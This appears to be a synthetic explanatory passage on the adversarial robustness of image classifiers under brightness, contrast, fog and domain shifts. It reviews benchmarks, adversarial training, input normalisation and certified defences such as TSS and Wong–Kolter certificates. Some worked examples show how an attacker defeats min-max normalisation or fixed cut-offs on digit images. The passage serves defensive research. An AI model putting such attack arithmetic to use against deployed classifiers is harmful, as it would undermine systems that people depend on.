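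Li and colleagues used a fast attack called MM5, which was strong enough for measuring robust accuracy here. They checked it against AutoAttack on ten networks, with the corruptions at middle strength. On the altered pictures, the two attacks' results never differed by more than 0.4 points, whereas PGD overstated robust accuracy by up to 5.6 points. For one of the ten, a Mądry-type network, clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 70.6% across all the shifts, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 49.3% to 29.1%. AutoAttack's success rate on correctly classified photographs therefore rose from 43% to 59%, so the photographs that the network still classified correctly were also easier to attack.

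### A fixed limit on a nearly flat picture

The scaled threshold αε, which shrinks the attacker's limit along with the contrast, gives much smaller limits than those the benchmark used. All limits in this table are in steps of 1/255. The "equivalent" columns show how large a change to the unaltered photograph would match the full limit on the corrupted one.

| Strength | CIFAR-10 α | Scaled limit (full: 8) | Equivalent on original | ImageNet α | Scaled limit (full: 4) | Equivalent on original |
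|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 3.2 | 20.0 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 53.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 80.0 |

At the strongest ImageNet setting, the attacker has the equivalent of 80 steps, or 0.31 on the 0 to 1 scale. This is slightly above the limit for black and white digits and far above what any photograph network in the benchmark learned to resist.

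Suppose a grey cat sits in front of a wall that is 38 steps brighter. In the unaltered CIFAR-10 photograph, an attacker can brighten the cat by 8 steps and darken the wall by 8, which removes 42% of the difference. When contrast is reduced at strength 4, the difference is only 11.4 steps, so the same attacker can erase it. With the scaled limit of 2.4 steps, the attacker could again remove 42%.

The size of this effect can be roughly estimated from another of the benchmark's tests, in which Li and colleagues attacked unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs with a limit of 12/255. The fitted line implies that a network with 50% robust accuracy at 8/255 keeps about 31% at 12/255. Consider a network with the same 85% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, but whose predictions didn't depend on contrast. At strength 1 it could keep at most 50% robust accuracy. At strengths 2 to 5, the fixed limit is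 equivalent to at least 16/255 on the original photograph, which is above 12/255, so the network could keep at most 31%. Its average robust accuracy over the five strengths would therefore be 35% or less, while its clean accuracy would stay at 85%.

A perfectly contrast-invariant network would thus lose at least 15 points in this test, and the attack's success rate against it would rise from 41% to at least 59%. The real networks' rate of 69% is not far above that minimum, and the invariant network's rate could well be higher than 59%, since limits of 20/255 or 53/255 are much harsher than 12/255. The fixed limit could therefore account for the whole rise in the success rate under contrast changes, but not for the loss of clean accuracy, which involves no attack.

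The 59% minimum also applies to fog on CIFAR-10, where the rate was 73%. On ImageNet, where every contrast strength is equivalent to at least 10/255, similar arithmetic gives a minimum of about 67%, while the rate in the table is 84%. These gaps are larger, but they don't prove a loss of robustness either, because the minimums are loose.

This difficulty has little effect on the brightness result. Changing the brightness doesn't change the contrast between grey pixels, so the scaled and full limits are nearly the same. The small fall in robust accuracy under brightness changes is therefore the most trustworthy of the three results, and it suggests that these networks keep most of their robustness when brightness changes uniformly.

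For contrast, a fairer test would be to attack the same public pictures at the scaled limits and compare the success rate with that on unaltered photographs at the full limit. This should work on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, rounding causes a problem at the two strongest settings if the flattened photographs are stored as ordinary image files. It can move a pixel by half a brightness level, which is more than the scaled limits of 0.4 and 0.2 levels. At strength 5, a photograph that originally used all 256 levels has only about 13 left, so even a perfect contrast correction couldn't restore all the detail.

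### Choosing a network by its ordinary score

The shifts lower robust accuracy a great deal but mostly keep networks in the same order. On CIFAR-10, the straight lines explain 99% of the variation in robust accuracy between networks under brightness changes (R² = 0.99), 97% under fog and 92% under contrast changes. Someone who needs a network for foggy photographs can therefore start with the ordinary leaderboard.

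Earlier work had found a linear relation for clean accuracy, but the relation did not have to hold for robustness too. According to the OODRobustBench website, improving one tends to reduce the other.

The slopes measure how much of an improvement in robust accuracy on ordinary photographs carries over to the shifted ones. On CIFAR-10, a network with ten more points of robust accuracy on ordinary photographs typically has almost ten more under brightness changes, but only about five more under fog and four more under contrast changes. On ImageNet, the same ten-point difference goes with about two more points under contrast changes and one more under fog. The most robust ImageNet network in the comparison had 59.8% robust accuracy on ordinary photographs and 23.6% across the shifts.

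Li and colleagues extended the lines to a hypothetical network with 100% ordinary robust accuracy. Across all the shifts, it would reach 66% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet, and they conclude that existing training methods may never give satisfactory robustness under shift. Under contrast changes alone, it would reach 34% on CIFAR-10. The extrapolation is long, since the best real CIFAR-10 network had about 71% ordinary robust accuracy. The contrast figure also depends on the fixed limit on the attacker's changes. At strength 5, an attacker can give the same colour to any two areas that differed by up to 107 steps in the original, and better training can't restore an object that the attacker has merged into its background.

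Robust accuracy on ordinary images is a less reliable guide to robust accuracy on shifted images when the candidate networks are all strong. For noise, fog and contrast, the fit between the two gets worse as weaker networks are excluded, and most of the outliers are strong networks. Two ImageNet networks had nearly equal robust accuracy on ordinary images, 47.9% and 48.3%, but across the shifts they had 15.8% and 20.4%. One CIFAR-10 network lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, where the average loss was 9. Anyone choosing among the top few networks would do better to attack each one on images from the intended setting.

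### Robustness in unseen domains

Real changes of setting rarely alter just the brightness or contrast. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on pictures from several sources, or domains, and attacked them on pictures from a domain left out of training. The PACS dataset has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, so a network might be trained on three of these styles and attacked on the fourth. In CAMELYON17, the network labels microscope images of tissue as cancerous or not, and the unseen domain is a different hospital.

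The table gives results for models adversarially trained with PGD and tested with AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 2/255. In each cell, the first figure is for the training domains and the second is for the unseen domain. The success rates can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% | 18% → 25% |
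| OfficeHome | 72.0% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 34.0% | 27% → 35% |
| VLCS | 79.7% → 69.2% | 58.8% → 47.1% | 26% → 32% |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% | 26% → 86% |
| CAMELYON17 | 95.3% → 91.4% | 83.3% → 61.0% | 13% → 33% |

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over to unseen domains, which fits the results on PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS but not those on TerraIncognita. On the first three datasets, most of the lost robust accuracy comes from ordinary errors, and the attack's success rate rises by only 6 to 7 points. TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras at different locations. At an unseen location, the network still recognises about a quarter of the animals but has almost no robustness.

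They describe the hospital result as promising because an ordinary network had almost no robust accuracy at the new hospital. Yet of their results, it most closely matches what Zhang and colleagues found on digits. Clean accuracy falls by only 4 points, while robust accuracy falls by 22 and the attack's success rate more than doubles. With TRADES training, that rate rises from 8% to 25%. A hospital that checked only clean accuracy would see little sign of the lost robustness. Tissue images from different laboratories often differ in staining and scanning, so colour and brightness may play a part, but the experiment didn't separate them from other differences.

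Visual similarity to the training pictures didn't predict how well robustness would transfer. Alhamoud and colleagues compared the PACS styles using FID, which is based on the features a network extracts from two sets of pictures and is higher when the sets are less similar. Photographs were the least similar to the other three styles, with a score of 34.3. But when they certified networks against shifting a picture sideways or up and down, the certified range was slightly larger on unseen photographs than on the styles used in training. Because this test moved the picture rather than changing pixel values, it bears only indirectly on ℓ∞ attacks. The result agrees with the digit experiment, where distances between features hardly changed even as the attack became far more successful.

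## Repairs: training, normalisation and certificates

The most direct repair is to train on pictures whose brightness and contrast vary. Zhang and colleagues expected this to remove some blind spots, but argued that nobody can enumerate all possible inputs from a high-dimensional dataset. That objection is weaker here because a uniform change of brightness and contrast has only two parameters. On digits, Ding and colleagues recovered nearly all the lost robustness by retraining at lower contrast, although they didn't try a brightness offset.

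### Training against the combined attack

Hsiung and colleagues applied this repair to colour photographs with what they call generalised adversarial training, which puts their composite attack inside the training loop in place of PGD. With contrast, brightness and ℓ∞ changes applied in that order, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{c,\,b,\,\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(\theta,\ \mathrm{clip}(cx+b)+\delta,\ y\big)\right]$$

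The full version also searches over hue, saturation and rotation, with seven gradient steps for each kind of change. All the pictures in a batch go through the changes in the same order, which is either random or learned. Training from scratch was unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues started from networks that already resisted ℓ∞ attacks.

They also tested an alternative that needs less computation. They altered the CIFAR-10 training pictures in advance, with random settings in a random order, then ran ordinary adversarial training on the altered pictures. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a percentage of all test pictures, for networks of the same design.

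| Training | Clean | Brightness only | Contrast only | ℓ∞ only (PGD) | ℓ∞ only (AutoAttack) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9 | 69.7 | 70.7 | 55.8 | 52.5 | 10.1 |
| TRADES, then randomly altered pictures | 85.4 | – | – | – | – | 21.2 |
| Generalised, random order | 83.4 | 81.7 | 81.0 | 43.6 | 40.0 | 30.7 |
| Generalised, learned order | 83.2 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 47.2 | 42.2 | 32.9 |

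Adding brightness and contrast changes to a PGD attack lowers the TRADES network's accuracy by another 46 points, and that of the network with the learned order by only 14. However, this repaired network is 1.7 points less accurate than the TRADES network on clean pictures and about 10 points less accurate under AutoAttack, which keeps to the original ℓ∞ limit. Some of that loss may come from the training on hue, saturation and rotation, which a defender worried only about brightness and contrast could leave out.

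Randomly altered pictures gave about half the gain, with no loss of clean accuracy. The starting network mattered a lot, since the same training reached only 8.8% when it began from an ordinary network. Drawing new random settings on every training pass might work better than altering the pictures once beforehand.

Learning the order of the changes added 2.2 points and roughly doubled the training time, from 28 to 55 hours on eight V100 graphics processors. These times exclude training the starting network.

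The benefit varies between datasets. On the SVHN house numbers, accuracy under the three-part attack rose from 21.2% to 35.6% and clean accuracy rose from 90.3% to 93.6%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 44.2% to 38.2%. On ImageNet, accuracy under the three-part attack rose only from 16.2% to 18.4%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell by more, from 28.9% to 20.9%.

All the accuracies under the combined attack may be too high, because Hsiung and colleagues tested the networks with the same kind of attack, over the same ranges, that they used in training. Running PGD at each setting in a grid of brightness and contrast values would be a more independent test.

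### Learning what changes from the pictures themselves

Unlike a change of brightness, the change from a sunny street to a snowy one has no simple formula. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, train a second network to make such changes. They start with two collections of unlabelled pictures, such as road signs in sun and in snow, which don't have to show the same signs. An existing image-translation method called MUNIT learns from these collections to separate what a picture shows from the conditions in which it was taken. The result is a function G(x, δ) that redraws picture x under new conditions. In most of their experiments δ is a list of eight numbers, which might control how heavy the snow is.

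The classifier's training then takes a familiar form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(\theta,\ G(x,\delta),\ y\big)\right]$$

Here δ selects conditions from the permitted set Δ instead of changing each pixel separately. Robey and colleagues propose three ways to handle the inner maximum. One tries k random values of δ and keeps the worst, another takes k gradient steps, and the last trains on random values without searching for the worst.

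Networks trained this way on ImageNet were up to 30 percentage points more accurate than the alternatives on some sets of photographs with corruptions such as snow, frost, and changes in brightness and contrast. Robey and colleagues also found that a function G learned on one dataset helped when they used it to train classifiers on another.

These gains are in accuracy on altered pictures with no ℓ∞ attack added. They therefore address a different failure from the one in the blind-spot experiment, where accuracy on the altered pictures was already good. The objective does not train the network to resist further changes to individual pixels. To add that, a defender would have to run PGD on the output of G inside the training loop, much as generalised adversarial training does with its fixed formulas. This could be useful for the hospital images, where nobody has a formula for the difference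 between two laboratories.

### Undoing the contrast change first

A defender could also leave the network unchanged and restore the picture's contrast before classifying it. This works perfectly under the scaled threshold if the defender knows α and β. Usually, though, the defender has only the picture and must estimate the constants from it.

The simplest estimate stretches the picture so that its darkest pixel becomes 0 and its brightest becomes 1:

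$$N(z)=\frac{z-\min(z)}{\max(z)-\min(z)}$$

If the original digit has at least one pure black pixel and one pure white one, N recovers it exactly from any transformed version. Changes in contrast and brightness therefore don't affect a network that receives N(z) instead of z, and the argument for the scaled threshold applies to that network.

That argument leaves out the fact that an attacker can darken a grey background more than a black one. A defender who knows the constants can clip a darkened pixel back to black and lose nothing, but one who estimates them treats that pixel as the new black level.

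Changing two pixels is enough to disable the defence. With α = 0.7 and β = 0, the background is 0.15, the strokes are 0.85 and the scaled threshold is 0.21. The attacker turns one background pixel black and one stroke pixel white, and both changes are within the threshold. The darkest pixel is now 0 and the brightest is 1, so N leaves the picture unchanged. The attacker can still use the other 782 pixels, so the success rate should stay close to the 82.45% achieved on these digits without normalisation.

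With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, normalisation still helps a little. The attacker darkens one background pixel from 0.30 to 0.09 and raises others to 0.51. After normalisation, the raised pixels are at

$$\frac{0.51-0.09}{1-0.09}\approx 0.46$$

They are at 0.46, well above the lower cut-off of the contest network's filters. With the true constants they would have been at 0.30, exactly at that cut-off.

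Estimates of the background level are harder to disturb when they depend on many pixels. If the defender uses the median pixel, the attacker has to darken 393 of the 784 pixels to lower the estimate by the full 0.21. On a digit with 600 background pixels, this leaves only 207 for false strokes, though those strokes still reach 0.46.

Adversarial training with N attached to the network wouldn't close the gap if all the training digits had full contrast, because no attack on them can push a pixel below black or above white. The training would have to include greyer digits, so the defender would also be using the first repair.

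When normalisation divides by α to restore contrast, it also enlarges the attacker's change, however accurately the constants are estimated. It can't restore detail lost to clipping either.

When nobody is attacking, the estimates are accurate and these problems mostly disappear. Normalisation should therefore help with ordinary exposure errors, including those in the brightened digits that Mu and Gilmer used.

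### How far one fixed cut-off can go

For digits, a defender can count every pixel above one fixed level as ink, which requires no estimation. With Zhang and colleagues' digit settings, one fixed level is enough for digits with only two pixel values under the scaled threshold, but not under the full threshold.

For the general condition, let t be the largest change the attacker can make to a pixel, and let β take any value from 0 to its maximum, (1 − α)/2. The brightest attacked background occurs at the largest offset and is 1 − α + t. The darkest attacked stroke occurs with no offset and is (1 + α)/2 − t. A cut-off can separate them only if

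$$1-\alpha+t \;<\; \frac{1+\alpha}{2}-t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad t<\frac{3\alpha-1}{4}$$

At α = 0.7 the limit on t is 0.275, between the two thresholds of 0.21 and 0.30. One cut-off can handle scale factors down to about 0.73 if the attacker's budget is always 0.3, or down to about 0.56 if the budget is 0.3α.

A cut-off that adapts to each picture can do worse than a fixed one. Suppose the classifier puts the cut-off halfway between the darkest and brightest pixels. With α = 0.7, β = 0.15 and a limit of 0.21, the attacker lowers one background pixel to 0.09 and every stroke pixel to 0.79. The cut-off falls to 0.44, so any background pixel that the attacker raises to 0.51 counts as ink. With a fixed cut-off of 0.58, the classifier reads the same picture correctly.

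Even with a cut-off at 0.58, the attacker can still flip some pixels in real digits, because the edges of their strokes contain grey pixels. On an unaltered digit, the attacker can flip pixels with values between 0.28 and 0.88. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, the attacker can flip pixels whose original values were between 0.1 and 0.7.

Whether the scheme works also depends on which transformations the attacker may use. If the attacker can dim the strokes to 0.7 on a black background, a further change of 0.21 lowers them to 0.49. An attacked background can reach 0.51 at the harshest of the original settings, so again no single cut-off works. On photographs, reducing every pixel to black or white would destroy much of the picture.

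### What the blind-spot attack does to certificates

Zhang and colleagues report blind spots in networks trained with provable defences, but their results do not contradict the proofs. Each of Wong and Kolter's certificates covers one image and one perturbation limit, ε. The same computation can certify a transformed image x′, and if it succeeds, no attack within ε of x′ can work. A certificate for the original image x does not cover images more than ε from x, where the blind-spot attack finds nearly all its additional successes.

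In this kind of defence, training improves the certificates only around training pictures, but Wong and Kolter also obtained certificates for most of their test digits. Zhang and colleagues' description of the defence as having "certifications only on training examples" is therefore not quite accurate.

The transformation reduces the share of pictures that can have a certificate. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, the attack found an adversarial example within 0.1 for 86.35% of the transformed digits that the network classified correctly, so at most 13.65% of them can have a certificate at that limit. A user who computed certificates on the greyer digits would see the problem without running an attack.

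Wong and Kolter also use certificates to detect attacks. The defender doesn't know the true label of an incoming picture, so they check whether the network gives every image within ε of it the same label as the picture itself. If so, the picture can't be an adversarial version of an image that the network classifies correctly. If not, the defender flags the picture.

This test catches every successful blind-spot attack, because the adversarial image lies within ε of x′ and has a different label from x′, so it can't pass. A certificate therefore detects the attack more reliably than distance from the training data in feature space, which Zhang and colleagues had found to be unreliable. But the test also raises false alarms. It flags at most 5.82% of ordinary digits, but with α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, it would flag at least 86% of the unattacked digits that the network classifies correctly. The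 warning is still useful, since the network isn't robust on those digits.

### Proofs about brightness and contrast

Wong and Kolter's certificates limit how far each pixel can move. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, instead certify a classifier against every brightness and contrast setting in a range, however far the pixels move. (Theirs is a different group from the one behind OODRobustBench.)

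One repair classifies a picture by voting. It makes many copies of the picture with random brightness and contrast, runs a network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose "car" wins 95% of the votes. If someone brightens the picture slightly before submitting it, the copies become slightly brighter on average, but most still fall in the range that the earlier copies covered, so the share of votes for "car" can drop only a little.

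For brightness alone, with random offsets drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the answer can't change for any offset smaller than

$$R=\frac{\tau}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here p_A is a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote, p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With τ = 0.25, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, R is about 0.41, so the picture could become brighter or darker by 0.41 on the 0 to 1 scale without changing the answer.

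Contrast complicates this because it rescales any brightness change that came before it. TSS writes the transformation as eᵏ(x + b), so that eᵏ is the scale factor. Applying one such change after another gives

$$e^{k_2}\left(e^{k_1}(x+b_1)+b_2\right)=e^{k_1+k_2}\left(x+b_1+e^{-k_1}b_2\right)$$

If an attacker has already changed the contrast by k₁, the random brightness b₂ acts as if it were larger or smaller by a factor of e^(−k₁). TSS adjusts the vote shares to allow for this, which gives p̃_A and p̃_B, and then certifies every pair (k, b) for which

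$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{k}{\sigma}\right)^2+\left(\frac{e^{k}b}{\tau}\right)^2}\;<\;\frac{1}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tilde p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(\tilde p_B)\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the random k.

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, extended the voting method to changes that have no simple formula, such as several kinds of blur. They train an image-to-image network to imitate the change, then prove a certificate for the imitation that allows for its error. The extension makes almost no difference for brightness and contrast, which have simple formulas.

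The table gives accuracy in percent when an attacker may choose any contrast and brightness in the range. A range of ±40% means a scale factor from 0.6 to 1.4 and an offset from −0.4 to 0.4. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories.

| Dataset | Range | Ordinary network, attacked | TSS, attacked | TSS, certified | GSmooth, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±50% | 93.2 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 97.7 |
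| CIFAR-10 | ±40% | 9.6 | 85.8 | 82.4 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ±40% | – | – | 41.4 | 42.3 |
| ImageNet | ±40% | 0.0 | 68.4 | 61.4 | – |

The ordinary networks classify 98.6%, 88.6% and 74.4% of the unaltered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures correctly, so on the first two datasets TSS provides a guarantee over this wide range with a fairly small loss of accuracy. However, it needs a lot of computation, with 100,000 random copies to certify one picture against brightness and contrast changes. Because the vote shares are estimates, each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence instead of certainty. Hao and colleagues also tested their approach on the public CIFAR-10 pictures with the brightness corruption. It scored 72.1%, compared with 82.4% for AugMix, which varies the training pictures but offers no guarantee.

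The certified range on MNIST includes every setting in the blind-spot experiment, since those have scale factors of at least 0.7 and offsets of at most 0.30 on the 0 to 1 scale. For 97.6% of digits, the TSS classifier provably gives the right answer at all those settings. But the networks in that experiment also gave the right answer on nearly all the transformed digits. They failed when the attacker added a small change to individual pixels, and the certificates in the table don't cover such changes.

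Some of TSS's other certificates do cover an added pixel change, combined with brightness and either rotation or resizing, but not with contrast. The added change can have a straight-line size of at most 0.05. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, this is about a quarter of one brightness step per value. An ℓ∞ attack that moves every value by 8/255 has a straight-line size of 1.74, or 35 times the limit. Moving every pixel of a digit by 0.3 gives 8.4. For rotations of up to 10 degrees with brightness changes of up to 10%, including even the small change that TSS allows lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.2% to 64.2%.

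Larger allowances are hard to certify because the straight-line size of an ℓ∞ change grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, so the same ε is harder to certify on a larger image. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work that found this weakness in the voting method.

### Covering both changes at once

Li and colleagues' method for rotation in *TSS* suggests how to get a joint guarantee. They can't check every angle, so they check a finite set and require each certificate to be large enough to cover the angles in between. The same method could work for brightness and contrast, using Wong and Kolter's ℓ∞ certificates.

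Each transformation can be described by its new black and white levels. If neither level moves by more than s, no pixel moves by more than s. A certificate of size r at one setting of these levels therefore also proves that the digit withstands any pixel change up to r − s at every setting within s of it.

A defender who wants to cover black levels from 0 to 0.10 and white levels from 0.90 to 1.00 could use five values of each, spaced 0.02 apart, so that every setting is within 0.01 of a grid point. Certificates of size 0.10 at all 25 grid points would then prove that a digit withstands any change of up to 0.09 at any setting in the range, which matches the scaled threshold for α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

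With the Wong and Kolter network from the blind-spot experiment, at most 19.3% of the correctly classified digits could pass, because the attack found adversarial examples within 0.09 for the other 80.7% at a black level of 0.10 and a white level of 1.00. A defender would have to train a new network for certificates on both the original and transformed digits. Using all 25 settings for every digit would take about 25 times as much computation. Wong and Kolter's digit network already took about five hours to train, and they estimated that this was 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Choosing one setting at random for each digit at each step would avoid the 25-fold increase, though it might take more steps to certify the same share of digits.
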